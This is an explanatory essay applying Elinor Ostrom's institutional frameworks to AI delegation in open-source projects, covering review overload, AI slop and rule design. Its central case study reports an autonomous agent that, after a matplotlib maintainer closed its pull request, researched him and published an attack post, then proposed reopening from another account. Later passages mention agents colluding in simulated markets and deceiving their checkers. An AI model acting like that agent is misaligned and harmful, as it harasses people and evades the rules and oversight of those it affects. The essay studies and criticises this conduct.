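# Ostrom's institutional frameworks as tools for studying AI delegation

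## The frameworks and the problem they are asked to study

The Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework and the social-ecological systems (SES) framework are tools for studying how people govern shared resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), who shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences, developed both with many colleagues. In this tradition, an institution is a set of shared rules, norms and strategies that structures repeated interaction, rather than an organisation. Some researchers now apply the frameworks to AI delegation, in which a person or organisation hands a task or decision to an AI system that acts for them. They hope to find where many delegations, each satisfactory to the user who made it, together degrade something all the users depend on.

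In a hypothetical volunteer software project, anyone can propose a change to the code by opening a pull request, and a handful of maintainers read each one and accept or reject it. A few hundred users each ask an AI coding agent to fix a bug that bothers them or to produce a contribution they can show an employer. Each agent does as instructed, the code runs, and the user is content. But the maintainers now have several times as many pull requests to read as last year, and no more free time to read them. Maintainers of real projects describe much the same problem.

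In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub for pull requests whose title or label marked them as "slop", meaning low-value AI output. They found 1,786, and the monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May. These came from 1,074 authors, and the median author had opened one, so a few heavy users do not explain the load. But only 76 of the repositories had any, and two of them held about 42 per cent of the total. The search also misses pull requests that maintainers close without marking them as slop, so the count is better evidence that the pattern exists than of how large it is.

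*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compares what happened in 294 widely used projects in 2025 with a projection of their earlier trends, instead of relying on labels. The number of pull requests rose, and the share that maintainers accepted fell. For one-time contributors, the acceptance rate was 18.18 per cent below the projection. That gap may also be due to other changes in 2025, so the figure does not isolate the effect of AI.

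Bad output is only part of the problem. The maintainers of curl, a widely installed tool for transferring data, stopped offering payment for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026, after a flood of baseless reports written by AI. By April, curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), baseless reports were no longer a problem, and 15 to 16 per cent of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, a rate at least as high as before AI. But reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and he expected the overload to get worse. On the Linux kernel's security list, different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs, until Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, 2026). These cases matter more for the argument than slop does,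 because better AI might cure slop, but a correct report can be a duplicate through no fault in the system that wrote it.

### Control by each user and control by all

An AI system is individually controlled if it does what its user or owner intends, whatever the effect on others. The aggregation problem is that users can each control their own system without together controlling the joint result.

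Suppose a pull request brings its contributor a benefit $b$, takes the contributor effort $c$ to prepare, and takes a reviewer time $r$ to check. The contributor submits it when $b > c$. The contributor doesn't factor in $r$ because someone else does the review, which makes $r$ what economists call an externality, as Baltes and colleagues point out. When a plausible change required days of learning the code, $c$ was high enough to keep out many pull requests that maintainers would otherwise have had to filter. An AI agent brings $c$ close to zero, so $b > c$ holds for almost any change that someone wants even slightly. The total review time, $N \times r$ for $N$ pull requests, then grows while the maintainers' hours do not. This happens even if the agent does what it is told. A more obedient and capable agent lowers $c$ further, although it may also lower $r$ if its work is easier to check.

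*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control in this sense is always relative to who holds it and at what level. In the software project, a contributor with a working agent is in control of getting a patch written and sent. Meanwhile, the maintainers, whose goal is a body of code that they have read and understand, may be losing control. The users as a whole may have no way to set a common goal.

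The best-known argument of this kind concerns whole societies. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that depends on taxes has reason to keep its citizens productive, and soldiers can refuse an order. As AI takes over the work, this dependence on people weakens, and firms and states that hold back from using AI fall behind their competitors. This can happen even while every AI system meets its local specification, so aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient". Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction.

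The software project shares the structure of that argument but not its mechanism. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about systems that stop needing people, whereas the maintainers are in trouble because the project still needs more people than it has. If they handed reviewing to AI as well, the queue might clear, but people would depend on a growing body of code that none of them had read, which is what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. Overloaded reviewers are therefore decent evidence that aligning each system separately is not enough, but weak evidence about where societies are heading.

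Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that reinforces the risk, and overlook that people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. He finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, citing the machine-breaking Luddites of 1811–1812 and the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. The AI policies of open-source software projects partly support his objection. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) counts 188 countermeasures against slop in these policies; 48.4 per cent consist of closing pull requests with little or no review and 20.8 per cent of banning or blocking users.

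Resistance does not necessarily fix the problem, though. Jedlička grants that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. Afroz and colleagues warn that defensive closures protect reviewers now but shut out the newcomers who would have become the next maintainers. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection and answer that pressure on one system spills into the others that people might use to restrain it. It seems fairly safe to assume that people respond, but it is much less clear that they can agree on a suitable rule early enough, and without closing what they meant to keep open. Ostrom studied much the same question among fishers and irrigators.

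### The IAD framework, part by part

Ostrom wanted to explain why many commons last for a very long time, contrary to Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the tragedy of the commons. In Hardin's example, each herder gains by adding an animal to a shared pasture while the harm from overgrazing falls on everyone, and the pasture fails unless private owners or a central authority take it over. McGinnis's *The IAD Framework in Action* reconstructs Ostrom's explanation in *Governing the Commons* (1990), which is that under some conditions the users write and enforce their own limits.

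Hardin's example conflates common-pool resources with open access, which Ostrom's tradition distinguishes. A common-pool resource, such as a fishing ground, is hard to keep users out of, and each use reduces it. Open access means that no rule limits who may take from the resource or how much. Reviewer attention, the limited time of those who check contributions, is a common-pool resource in any project that welcomes contributions from strangers, and it comes close to open access only where the maintainers have set no limits. Projects increasingly treat this attention as something to protect in their AI policies, according to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). An epistemic commons is a shared means of knowing, such as an encyclopedia, peer review or a public question-and-answer site, and many of these depend on reviewer attention to stay reliable.

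The IAD framework lists what to examine when people use or maintain something together. Ostrom (2011), in *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, begins with three outside factors that shape the situation before anybody acts in it. Biophysical or material conditions are what nature and technology make possible, and how much time or effort it takes. In the software project, an agent drafts a change in minutes, a person may need an hour to read it, and the hosting site accepts submissions from anywhere. The attributes of the community include what its members value, know and expect of each other. In this project, a few maintainers have worked together for years and most contributors are strangers. Rules-in-use are the rules that people know, follow and enforce, whether or not they are written down. A requirement in the contributing guide to disclose AI use is only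 a rule-in-form, or a rule on paper, if nobody acts on it.

These factors meet in the action situation, the framework's unit of analysis, where people in positions choose actions that jointly produce outcomes. It has seven working parts, and for each Ostrom gives questions about fish, water and fodder. The right-hand column below is an application to AI delegation, not one of Ostrom's findings, and it treats the AI agent as the contributor's tool.

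| Working part | Ostrom's question about a harvested resource | The software project |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Who takes from the resource, and how many are they? | Maintainers, regular contributors, strangers who each send one change |
| Positions | What roles exist, such as member, guard or chair? | Contributor, reviewer, maintainer with the right to accept changes |
| Actions | Which harvesting methods do people use? | Write a change or delegate it; submit it; review, accept, ignore or close it |
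| Outcomes | What do people's actions affect, and through what chain of events? | Repaired bugs, new faults that slip through, a longer queue, maintainers who quit |
| Control | Do people act on their own initiative or need a permit? | A contributor submits alone; acceptance needs a maintainer; nobody decides the total |
| Information | What do people know about the resource and about how their actions add up? | Contributors seldom know how stretched reviewers are; reviewers seldom know how much the contributor checked |
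| Costs and benefits | What does each action cost, and what does it bring? | The contributor pays little and gains a repair or a credit; the reviewer pays in hours |

The aggregation problem belongs in the row on control. Each contributor controls one submission and each maintainer controls one acceptance, but no position carries authority over how many submissions arrive. Limiting the number per person, as GitHub began to allow for open pull requests in June 2026, might achieve little. In the sample of Raskin and colleagues, even a lifetime allowance of one pull request per person would have let through 1,074 of the 1,786, because so many different people sent them. The Linux case suggests a remedy in the row on information instead. Someone who writes to a private security list cannot see that eight others have reported the same bug, and making those reports visible to them might save more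 time than a quota.

Participants' choices produce interactions, which lead to outcomes that people then judge. Ostrom discusses six criteria for judging them: economic efficiency; fiscal equivalence, which means that those who benefit from a service bear its cost; redistribution to people in need; accountability; fit with the values of those involved; and sustainability. An outcome can do well on one criterion and badly on another, so the claim that AI delegation "harms the commons" is incomplete unless it specifies which criterion has suffered. The large number of accurate reports sent to curl may well be a gain in efficiency, since each one leads to a repair in software that a great many people run. It does badly on fiscal equivalence, because the companies and users who benefit do not check the reports. Its sustainability depends on how long the maintainers can keep checking them.

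After evaluating an outcome, people who dislike it may act differently next time or change the outside factors, especially the rules. Ostrom sorts rules into seven types, each affecting one working part of the situation, and distinguishes everyday actions from making rules and from deciding who makes them. When maintainers stop reviewing and discuss whether to accept any AI-written changes, they move into another action situation, whose outcome is a rule for the original one. McGinnis identifies four such situations at the core of most commons: taking from the resource, maintaining it, making rules, and monitoring and punishing breaches. In the software project, these correspond to submitting changes, recruiting and training reviewers, writing the contribution policy, and enforcing it. Other action situations lie outside the project, such as the job market in which employers count contributions.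 McGinnis adds that rules tend to change more slowly than individual choices, so a new problem can develop much faster than the response to it.

### What a framework can and cannot tell anyone

Ostrom distinguishes between frameworks, theories and models, terms that social scientists often use interchangeably. A framework lists the elements that anyone explaining a given kind of event has to consider. A theory selects the elements that matter for a particular question and makes general assumptions about their strength. A model uses precise assumptions about a few variables to derive a prediction. One framework can accommodate many theories, and most theories can accommodate many models.

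Her account of open access shows the difference. Her model assumes that nothing limits the number of users or their harvest, that net benefits rise with the first units taken and then fall, and that each user decides alone. It predicts that users will race to use up the resource. Ostrom reports that field studies and laboratory experiments strongly support this prediction where users cannot communicate and learn about each other's behaviour, or have no part in changing the rules. Communication generally improves joint results in the laboratory. In the field, a few face-to-face meetings usually do not help, but repeated ones do.

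The IAD framework by itself therefore doesn't predict whether AI will exhaust the software project's reviewers. Anyone who forecasts collapse is relying on something like the open-access model and has to defend its assumptions. Maintainers can talk to each other and change their rules, which makes collapse less likely, but one-time contributors never have the repeated conversations that helped Ostrom's resource users, which makes it more likely.

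Unlike a model, the framework cannot easily turn out wrong, because an analyst can fill in its seven working parts for almost any group of people. A completed table is therefore no evidence that the analyst has discovered anything. The framework is useful when its questions help people notice something they would otherwise have missed, such as the weakness of a per-person limit when the load comes from a thousand strangers.

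### The SES framework

Ostrom added the SES framework because ecologists did not find the IAD framework relevant to their work. The IAD framework divided the social world into many variables but put everything about nature into one term, the biophysical world. The SES framework keeps the action situation at the centre and surrounds it with four groups of variables: the resource system (a fishery), the resource units (the fish), the governance system (the organisations and rules) and the actors. Wider economic and political settings and neighbouring ecosystems surround these groups. Analysts can divide each group into more specific attributes, such as the size of the resource or the number of its users, some of which are associated with successful self-organisation. In the software project, by extension, the resource system is the pool of people able to review, the units are their hours, the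 governance system includes both the maintainers' policy and the hosting site's settings, and the actors are contributors, maintainers and users. Ostrom expected researchers to go on using the IAD framework alone where ecological variables matter little. A digital project has no ecology in her sense, but its resource has properties of its own, such as reviewers' ability to decide to leave, which fish do not have.

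### What kinds of evidence exist

Scholars have applied Ostrom's ideas to digital settings since the 1990s, beginning with the internet and the discussion network Usenet. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (2025) recounts this history and applies the IAD framework to software projects. Few studies apply Ostrom's ideas directly to AI. Baltes and colleagues turn her eight design principles for lasting commons into advice on slop, but don't use the IAD framework. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) uses the framework to study populations of AI agents, and cautions that theories about people are only a starting point because agents can be copied, replaced or reconfigured. Much of what can be said about AI delegation in these terms therefore comes from applying the frameworks to it, using quite different kinds of evidence.

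Conceptual analysis can show where a harm could arise, but not that it does. Models and simulations show what follows from stated assumptions. Experiments show whether people or AI agents behave that way when one rule changes, though in a setting simpler than any real project. Coding the text of policies, as in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, identifies the rules-in-form. To identify the rules-in-use, researchers need to observe conduct, such as how maintainers label and close pull requests, but they can seldom tell the reasons from conduct alone. In the sample of Raskin and colleagues, maintainers gave no reason for most of the pull requests they closed or flagged.

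Case histories show the order of events and the length of delays, but a single case is rarely enough to separate causes. Slop reports to curl stopped soon after the payments did, but AI tools were also improving at the time, and Stenberg's account cannot show which change was responsible. Comparisons of many cases can show which conditions accompany lasting governance if coders interpret the cases consistently and the sample includes failures. The comparisons in Ostrom's research programme mostly concern forests, fisheries and irrigation. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether their results hold when the resource is human attention and the pressure comes from software that anyone can run.

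## Whether an AI agent is a participant or a tool

Anyone who applies the IAD framework to AI delegation has to decide whether the AI agent is a participant or a tool. For Ostrom, a participant is a decision-making entity that holds a position and can choose among the actions open to it. To explain what a participant does, an analyst also has to make assumptions about what information it has and how it responds to costs and benefits. Firms and governments can be participants, as well as individual people. But Ostrom did not have AI agents in mind, so applying her criteria to them is the analyst's extension of her framework.

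Whether an AI agent is classed as a participant or a tool matters little when a programmer uses it to draft code and then reads the result. The classification mattered much more in February 2026, when an AI agent with almost no supervision submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library, and then published an attack on the volunteer who rejected the change.

### The matplotlib and SymPy incident

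The agent was called MJ Rathbun and used the GitHub account crabby-rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer. Its pull request to matplotlib offered a small gain in speed. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026), which compares AI policies at six open-source organisations, dates the request to 9 February. The correct date is almost certainly 10 February, which appears on the copy of the GitHub page in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*. The account's activity data also fit this date, because they place the request in an unbroken stretch of work that began that evening.

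Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the request on 11 February. Manita and Amari attribute the closure to matplotlib's standing ban on bots and agents opening pull requests or posting comments. In his closing comment, Shambaugh gave the narrower reason that the contributor's website identified it as an OpenClaw agent and the issue was meant for human contributors. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he cites both the general policy and the purpose of the issue. He had spent longer writing up the issue than it would have taken him to fix it, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it.

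Longterm Wiki's *OpenClaw Matplotlib Incident (2026)* (2026) reports that the agent published a blog post about Shambaugh some 30 to 40 minutes after the pull request was closed. The agent had searched his contribution history for signs of hypocrisy, and its post attributed his decision to insecurity. It then linked to the post from the closed pull request. In a second post, *Two Hours of War*, crabby-rathbun (2026) listed next steps that included possibly appealing to matplotlib's other maintainers and documenting future incidents "to build a case for AI contributor rights". The agent apologized later that day.

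The same account also sent a pull request to SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, on 11 or 12 February (Manita and Amari give both dates). Contributors recognised the account and raised the matter on the project's mailing list. SymPy had adopted an AI policy only weeks before, but it was written on the assumption that a human would operate the AI tool and take responsibility for the contribution. Manita and Amari attribute this diagnosis to the community, but they cite Manita's proposal to amend the policy, which SymPy had not adopted by May. The proposal is therefore better evidence of one contributor's conclusion than of the project's agreement.

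In the mailing-list thread *SWE-agent paper uses SymPy* (2024), the SymPy developer Aaron Meurer had already asked people not to use AI to open pull requests there automatically, but SymPy's written policy did not include this rule. SciPy's *AI Policy*, which is largely based on SymPy's, does prohibit agents from submitting pull requests autonomously and requires a human to check the code and submit it.

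The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator calls the project a "social experiment". The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them, open pull requests and blog about the work. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but nobody has verified any of this. One line of the statement says that the operator "did tell it what to say", presumably a slip for "did not".

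Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. Part of his evidence is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because the operator could have sent an instruction at any time in those eight hours.

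### The agent against Ostrom's criteria

In practice, crabby-rathbun held the position of contributor. GitHub let the account open a pull request, as it would any other account, and maintainers had to deal with the result. Matplotlib's rules gave agents no such position, but that does not rule out treating the agent as a participant. Poachers have no right to fish either, but an analyst studying a fishery has to include them to count the catch correctly.

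It is less clear that the agent could fill the whole position. The agent complained in crabby-rathbun's post that open source should be about the quality of the code and not the identity of the contributor. Maintainers also use small tasks to train people who may stay, which weakens an argument based only on code. Shambaugh considers that effort wasted on an agent that will not retain the lesson.

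The agent also seems to have had a choice of actions. After the closure it could have dropped the matter, asked for another task or written politely to the maintainers, and the operator claims to have left the response to it. For this criterion, it is enough that several actions were open and that the agent's own processing, rather than an instruction, selected one; the IAD framework does not require a participant to be conscious or have free will. If the operator did order the attack, the agent does not meet the criterion for the attack, though it may still meet it for the pull request.

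The agent also had information, since it could read the issue, the closing comment and Shambaugh's public record. OpenClaw agents have a "soul" document, a text file that sets out their personality. According to this agent's document, it began each session afresh and its files were its memory. Anyone able to edit those files, including the agent itself, could therefore change the information it had about its past dealings with a project. The soul document included an invitation for the agent to make changes.

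Costs and benefits are the hardest criterion to satisfy, because an agent can respond to a penalty without bearing it. A language model may well change its output when its input includes a warning or a threatened ban. The apology looks like such a response, but the operator had also told the agent to "act more professional", and that instruction may have prompted it instead. The operator paid for the computing, and whoever loses a GitHub account can open another. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* warns that an operator can also copy or replace the agent. Ostrom's resource users, by contrast, mostly had to go on living with their neighbours, so her explanations of why people keep rules apply least well to AI agents on this criterion.

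### Equipment, participant or hired agent

On the equipment view, the user is the participant and the AI agent is one of the material conditions, like a faster boat in a fishery. The main argument for this view is about responsibility. In a comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg writes that AI cannot assume responsibility any more than a typewriter can, and that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without seeing the prompt. There is also a legal reason to hold this view. Open-source projects ask contributors to vouch for the origin of their code, and Manita and Amari point out that an AI agent has no legal standing to give such a warranty and no insurance to pay for a breach.

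SymPy's policy assumes the equipment view. So does much of the policy of LLVM, a compiler project, which treats the contributor as always the author and fully accountable. Bans on autonomous submission, such as SciPy's, also fit this view because they try to keep it true by requiring a person to submit every pull request. The bans do not explain what happens when an agent submits one anyway.

The argument for treating the agent as a participant is that some outcomes can't be explained otherwise. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, cite market simulations in which AI agents divide up a market or compete less without being told to collude. Each agent pursues the goal it was given. If the analyst lists only the owners, each of whom asked for profit, the analysis includes nobody who chose to collude. Pierucci and colleagues propose governing the agents directly through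 a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. Monitoring, prizes and sanctions are then supposed to make compliance the agent's best option. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* also treats agents as participants.

This is more plausible in a closed market than in an open software project. Whoever runs a market can log each trade and withhold access, whereas a banned GitHub user can come back under another name. Longterm Wiki reports that crabby-rathbun suggested closing the request and reopening it from a different account. Pierucci and colleagues don't rely on training alone because, they argue, capable agents may acquire hidden objectives and deceive the people who check them. But if the designers of an institution don't know what an agent is pursuing, they can't be confident that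 a given prize or penalty will steer it.

The hired-agent view, borrowed from law and economics, treats the AI agent as resembling an employee with some discretion, while the principal who gave it the job remains answerable for how it does it. The analysis therefore includes both the agent's choices and the owner's responsibility. Shambaugh assumes something like this view when he calls for operator liability and ways to trace agents to their owners. According to Longterm Wiki, another matplotlib maintainer, Tim Hoffmann, told the agent that the project expects the person who runs an agent to review its code. The Agentic AI Profile, a voluntary risk-management standard from the University of California, Berkeley, is also close to this view because it asks organisations to define, before an agent acts, what it may do autonomously.

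Crabby-rathbun itself posted an objection, which Shambaugh quotes with a warning that the comment seems confused. The agent argued that a boss can correct, retrain or dismiss a human subordinate, while an operator can do little except add a note to the agent's instructions, and that in this case the guidance came only after the attack. The claim about control is wrong, because an operator can switch an agent off, which is easier than dismissing a person. The timing doesn't excuse the operator either, because the operator had told the agent to reply without asking.

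The analogy has a different weakness. A human employee has wages, a reputation and legal duties, so a wronged outsider can often hold the employee to account as well as the employer. With an AI agent, a sanction penalizes no one unless it reaches the principal. Under the hired-agent view, the principal is responsible, but there is no way to enforce that responsibility if the principal is anonymous.

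### How the answer changes with the mode of contribution

Manita and Amari distinguish four modes of AI contribution and argue that projects most often go wrong by treating all four as the same. The first two columns below give their distinctions. The codings on the right come from applying the IAD framework and are not part of their paper.

| Mode | What the person and the AI system do | Coding that fits best |
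|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted | A person writes the contribution with AI as an aid and remains responsible | Equipment |
| AI-generated | An AI system produces substantial content; a person submits it | Equipment, with a record of what the person checked |
| Semi-autonomous | An agent carries out several steps; a person approves the final submission | Hired agent, or equipment if the person really reviews the work |
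| Autonomous | An agent opens issues, sends pull requests or comments without meaningful approval of each act | Participant or hired agent |

The label "AI-generated" describes where the content came from, not how much freedom the system had, so it can also apply to semi-autonomous work. "Meaningful" approval is also hard to define. Someone who approves fifty pull requests in ten minutes has formally decided whether each one goes ahead, but has made few of the choices that matter to a reviewer.

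An AI agent can be a participant in one act and a tool in another, so each act should be coded separately. For example, crabby-rathbun may have sent its pull request autonomously and then published the attack with its operator's approval. If so, the two acts should be coded differently. Maintainers can't see whether an agent acted autonomously, and contributors don't reliably tell them. In *PR descriptions being deleted*, a thread on SymPy's mailing list, one poster says contributors quite commonly delete the section of the pull request form that asks about AI use.

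### What each coding loses, and whether linking positions helps

If an analyst codes crabby-rathbun as equipment, the operator becomes the contributor who sent the change, was refused and attacked the maintainer. The analyst would record the agent's unrequested acts as the operator's choices, look for a motive such as anger at the refusal, and recommend deterring people who harass maintainers. By Shambaugh's estimate of the odds, that explanation is probably wrong. The operator's role was to set up a system that could publish text about named people without anyone reading it first.

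If an analyst codes the agent as the only participant, the case describes a contributor who broke the rules, met with public disapproval and apologised. That description omits the operator's decisions, including the instruction to respond without asking and the decision to leave the agent running for six days after the attack. The analyst would then probably recommend banning the account, which does little about an operator who can open another.

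An analyst can reduce both losses by coding the operator and the agent as two linked positions, then recording what the operator authorised, what the operator learned about the agent's acts and when, who could stop the agent, and who answers to the people it affects. In the matplotlib case, the operator gave the agent broad authority to submit code and reply to comments, and could have stopped it at any time, but says they learned of the attack afterwards. Shambaugh, who had the strongest reason to want the agent stopped, did not know whom to ask. Requiring every agent's account to name a reachable operator would address that gap more directly than banning the account, although an operator determined to stay anonymous could give a false name.

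This seems the best of the available codings for autonomous work, but it requires facts that are often missing. In the six days before the operator came forward, an analyst could have filled in almost nothing about the link. Even the authorisation is uncertain, because the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" entered the agent's soul document, and the agent may have added it. Two positions may also be too few, because each company that provided a model had some power to refuse the agent's requests. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. One incident also doesn't show how often any of this matters, and Manita and Amari caution that the direct evidence on autonomous contributors comes mostly from this single account.

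Linked positions also change how an analyst counts the users of a shared resource. One operator with a hundred agents can create as much work for reviewers as a hundred contributors, so an estimate of the load has to count the agents or their submissions. But maintainers who want to negotiate a limit need to persuade only the operator.

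## The seven rule types as a checklist for what delegation changes

The IAD framework sorts rules, including limits on what operators and their agents may do, by the part of the action situation they change. In *Understanding Institutional Diversity*, Ostrom (2005) breaks a rule into five elements: the people it applies to; whether they must, must not or may do something; the act or outcome, which she calls the aim; the conditions under which the rule applies; and the consequence of breaking it. She classifies each rule by its aim. Suppose a project requires contributors to disclose AI use when they open a pull request, and lets maintainers close the request if they don't. The aim is to disclose, so this is an information rule, although the threat of closure also changes what the contributor stands to lose.

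Position rules create roles, such as contributor and maintainer. Boundary rules determine who may enter a role and how they enter and leave it. Choice rules set what someone in a role must, may or must not do at a given point. Aggregation rules determine whose agreement a decision needs. For example, a bank clerk may open a safe-deposit box only if the owner signs and brings a second key. Information rules govern what people must disclose, through which channels, and what they must keep secret. Payoff rules assign rewards and penalties. Scope rules limit outcomes rather than acts, as when a regulator sets a performance target and lets each firm decide how to reach it.

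Few groups have an explicit rule of every type, so Ostrom also gives a default condition for each, which holds if nobody has made a rule of that type. Her defaults assume a legal system in which people may do whatever no rule forbids. If all seven defaults are in force at once, the physical world alone determines the structure of the situation, a condition she likens to Hobbes's state of nature. A new technology therefore has its most direct effect where a group has left a default in place, because people there may do whatever the technology makes possible.

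### The software project before and after delegation

The verbs and default conditions in the table below paraphrase Ostrom. The two right-hand columns apply her rule types to the hypothetical software project and are not her findings.

| Rule type and its basic verb | Default if no rule exists | Before delegation | After delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position (be) | There is only one position | The contributor wrote the change and can answer for it | One person asks for the change and an agent writes it, but the project still has only the one role of contributor |
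| Boundary (enter or leave) | Anyone can hold the position | Anyone may contribute, but learning the code takes days, which keeps most people out | Anyone may contribute, and an agent drafts a plausible patch in minutes |
| Choice (do) | Each person can take any physically possible action | Nobody limits the number of open pull requests, and a person manages one or two | Nobody limits the number, and a person with agents opens twenty in an evening |
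| Aggregation (jointly affect) | People act independently, and physical circumstances combine their acts into an outcome | One maintainer must approve, so at least two people have understood the change | One maintainer must approve, and may be the only person who has read the change |
| Information (send or receive) | Anyone can communicate anything through any available channel | The contributor must explain the change, and a muddled explanation reveals a misunderstanding | The contributor must explain the change, and the agent writes a fluent explanation either way |
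| Payoff (pay or receive) | People keep whatever they can physically obtain and defend | A maintainer may close a poor pull request, which costs the contributor days of wasted work | A maintainer may close it, which costs the contributor a few minutes |
| Scope (occur) | People can bring about any physically possible outcome | Every change must pass its tests, which the author wrote to reproduce the bug | Every change must pass its tests, but the agent may have written tests that would pass without the change |

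Real projects provide evidence for some of these changes. The policy of Apache Flink, a data-processing system, lists "tests that do not exercise the change" as one sign of unreviewed AI output, according to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*. Afroz and colleagues quote a mentor who could once tell from a patch what had confused a newcomer and which design decisions had been difficult, and who finds that AI now hides both. The aggregation row is more speculative. Maintainers can see that a contributor approved a pull request by sending it, but they can't directly tell whether that person read the code.

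### Rules that rest on human limits

The project has not rewritten any rule in the table. Delegation can change how a rule works without changing its text, because many rules relied on human effort, speed or accountability without mentioning them. Ostrom's examples show that a rule's effect depends on its surroundings. A fee of one dollar an hour for a tennis court is a low barrier in a rich neighbourhood but may exclude many players in a poor one. She also notes that entry costs depend on the technology of production, since few firms can enter a business that requires a large investment before production begins.

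In her 2011 article, Ostrom describes a related way technology undermines rules. It changes the events a rule applies to, so people may stop agreeing on what the rule's words mean. For example, "tested by the contributor" becomes ambiguous if an agent ran the tests. But a rule can also weaken while its meaning stays clear. Everyone in the software project can agree on what it means for one maintainer to approve a change, yet that approval may protect them less than it used to.

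The boundary row is the clearest case of a hidden reliance on effort. The project never had a boundary rule, so Ostrom's default applied and anyone could be a contributor. The effort of writing a patch limited contributions in place of such a rule. The developers of Ghostty, a terminal program, write in their policy that AI coding has removed "natural effort-based backpressure", meaning resistance that slowed the flow of poor contributions. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026), a study of AI policies from 209 open-source projects, quotes this line and develops the idea into a model of reviewing as an investment under uncertainty.

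In that model, effort was evidence to maintainers that a patch might be good enough to accept, and that a newcomer whose patch was weak might still be worth teaching. Reviewing a weak patch could therefore be worthwhile if its author stayed and became a maintainer. An AI agent can produce the patch, the explanation, the tests and the replies to review comments, so none of these is reliable evidence of interest any more. The developers of the programming language Zig ban AI contributions altogether, partly because reviewing them doesn't help bring in trustworthy new contributors.

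Robles and German based their model on earlier research and the reasons that projects give in their policies. They did not measure how well effort had predicted good work. Effort was surely an imperfect filter, because learning a large codebase takes free time that some capable people do not have. Robles and German accept that AI can help contributors understand unfamiliar code and express themselves clearly. Restoring the old barrier would again exclude some capable people who lack the time.

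Projects rely on human speed most visibly when they share out simple tasks. Many label some tasks "good first issue" so that newcomers can learn on them, and a contributor claims one by asking for it. This spreads the tasks around as long as each person needs a few days to finish one. Practitioners quoted by Afroz and colleagues describe contributors who now take most of the simplest tasks for themselves, and one says their project has stopped assigning issues. LLVM's developers responded by forbidding AI tools on tasks with this label, an explicit rule to preserve the sharing that the pace of human work used to ensure.

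Accountability rules often rely on the signer knowing how the work was produced. Some projects require contributors to sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. Someone who wrote every line usually knows whether any of it came from elsewhere, but someone who signs in good faith for an agent's code may have no way to know. The Linux kernel requires a human sign-off and an "Assisted-by" tag that discloses the use of AI. This keeps a person answerable for the code and alerts the reviewer, but it doesn't tell the signer where the code came from.

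Hidden human limits may matter even in professions with much stricter rules than open-source software. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) applies all seven rule types to the oversight of clinical decisions in England and Wales. To enter a senior role, a doctor needs licences, training records and a minimum number of hours of practice. Morgan and colleagues warn that automating parts of the work may remove the experience doctors later need to oversee an AI system. A trainee could then complete the required hours without gaining the skill they were supposed to provide. Senior doctors also check a junior colleague's recommendation by asking about the reasoning behind it, and an AI system's errors may be harder to trace this way. Morgan and colleagues present their analysis as an illustration drawn mainly from published literature, so it is better evidence of where oversight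 could weaken than of whether it has.

An analyst can look for hidden limits by asking of each rule what would happen if the required act took no effort or time and had no consequences for the person who ordered it. This test is an addition to Ostrom's checklist, and it also applies to the new rules that projects adopt. Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, asks contributors to get approval before they send a large change. That probably saves time, because a proposal is shorter than a thousand lines of code. But the requirement still relies partly on the effort of writing, and an agent can write proposals too. PocketBase, a database program, temporarily stopped everyone except existing collaborators from opening pull requests. This rule does not depend on effort, but it shuts out careful newcomers along with careless ones.

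### Vulnerability reports at curl

Reporting a vulnerability to curl is a different action situation from submitting code. The reporter privately describes a possible flaw and, during the six years of payments, could earn money if the maintainers confirmed it. Afroz and colleagues report that, before the payments ended, AI-generated submissions reduced the share of valid reports from about one in six to between one in twenty and one in thirty.

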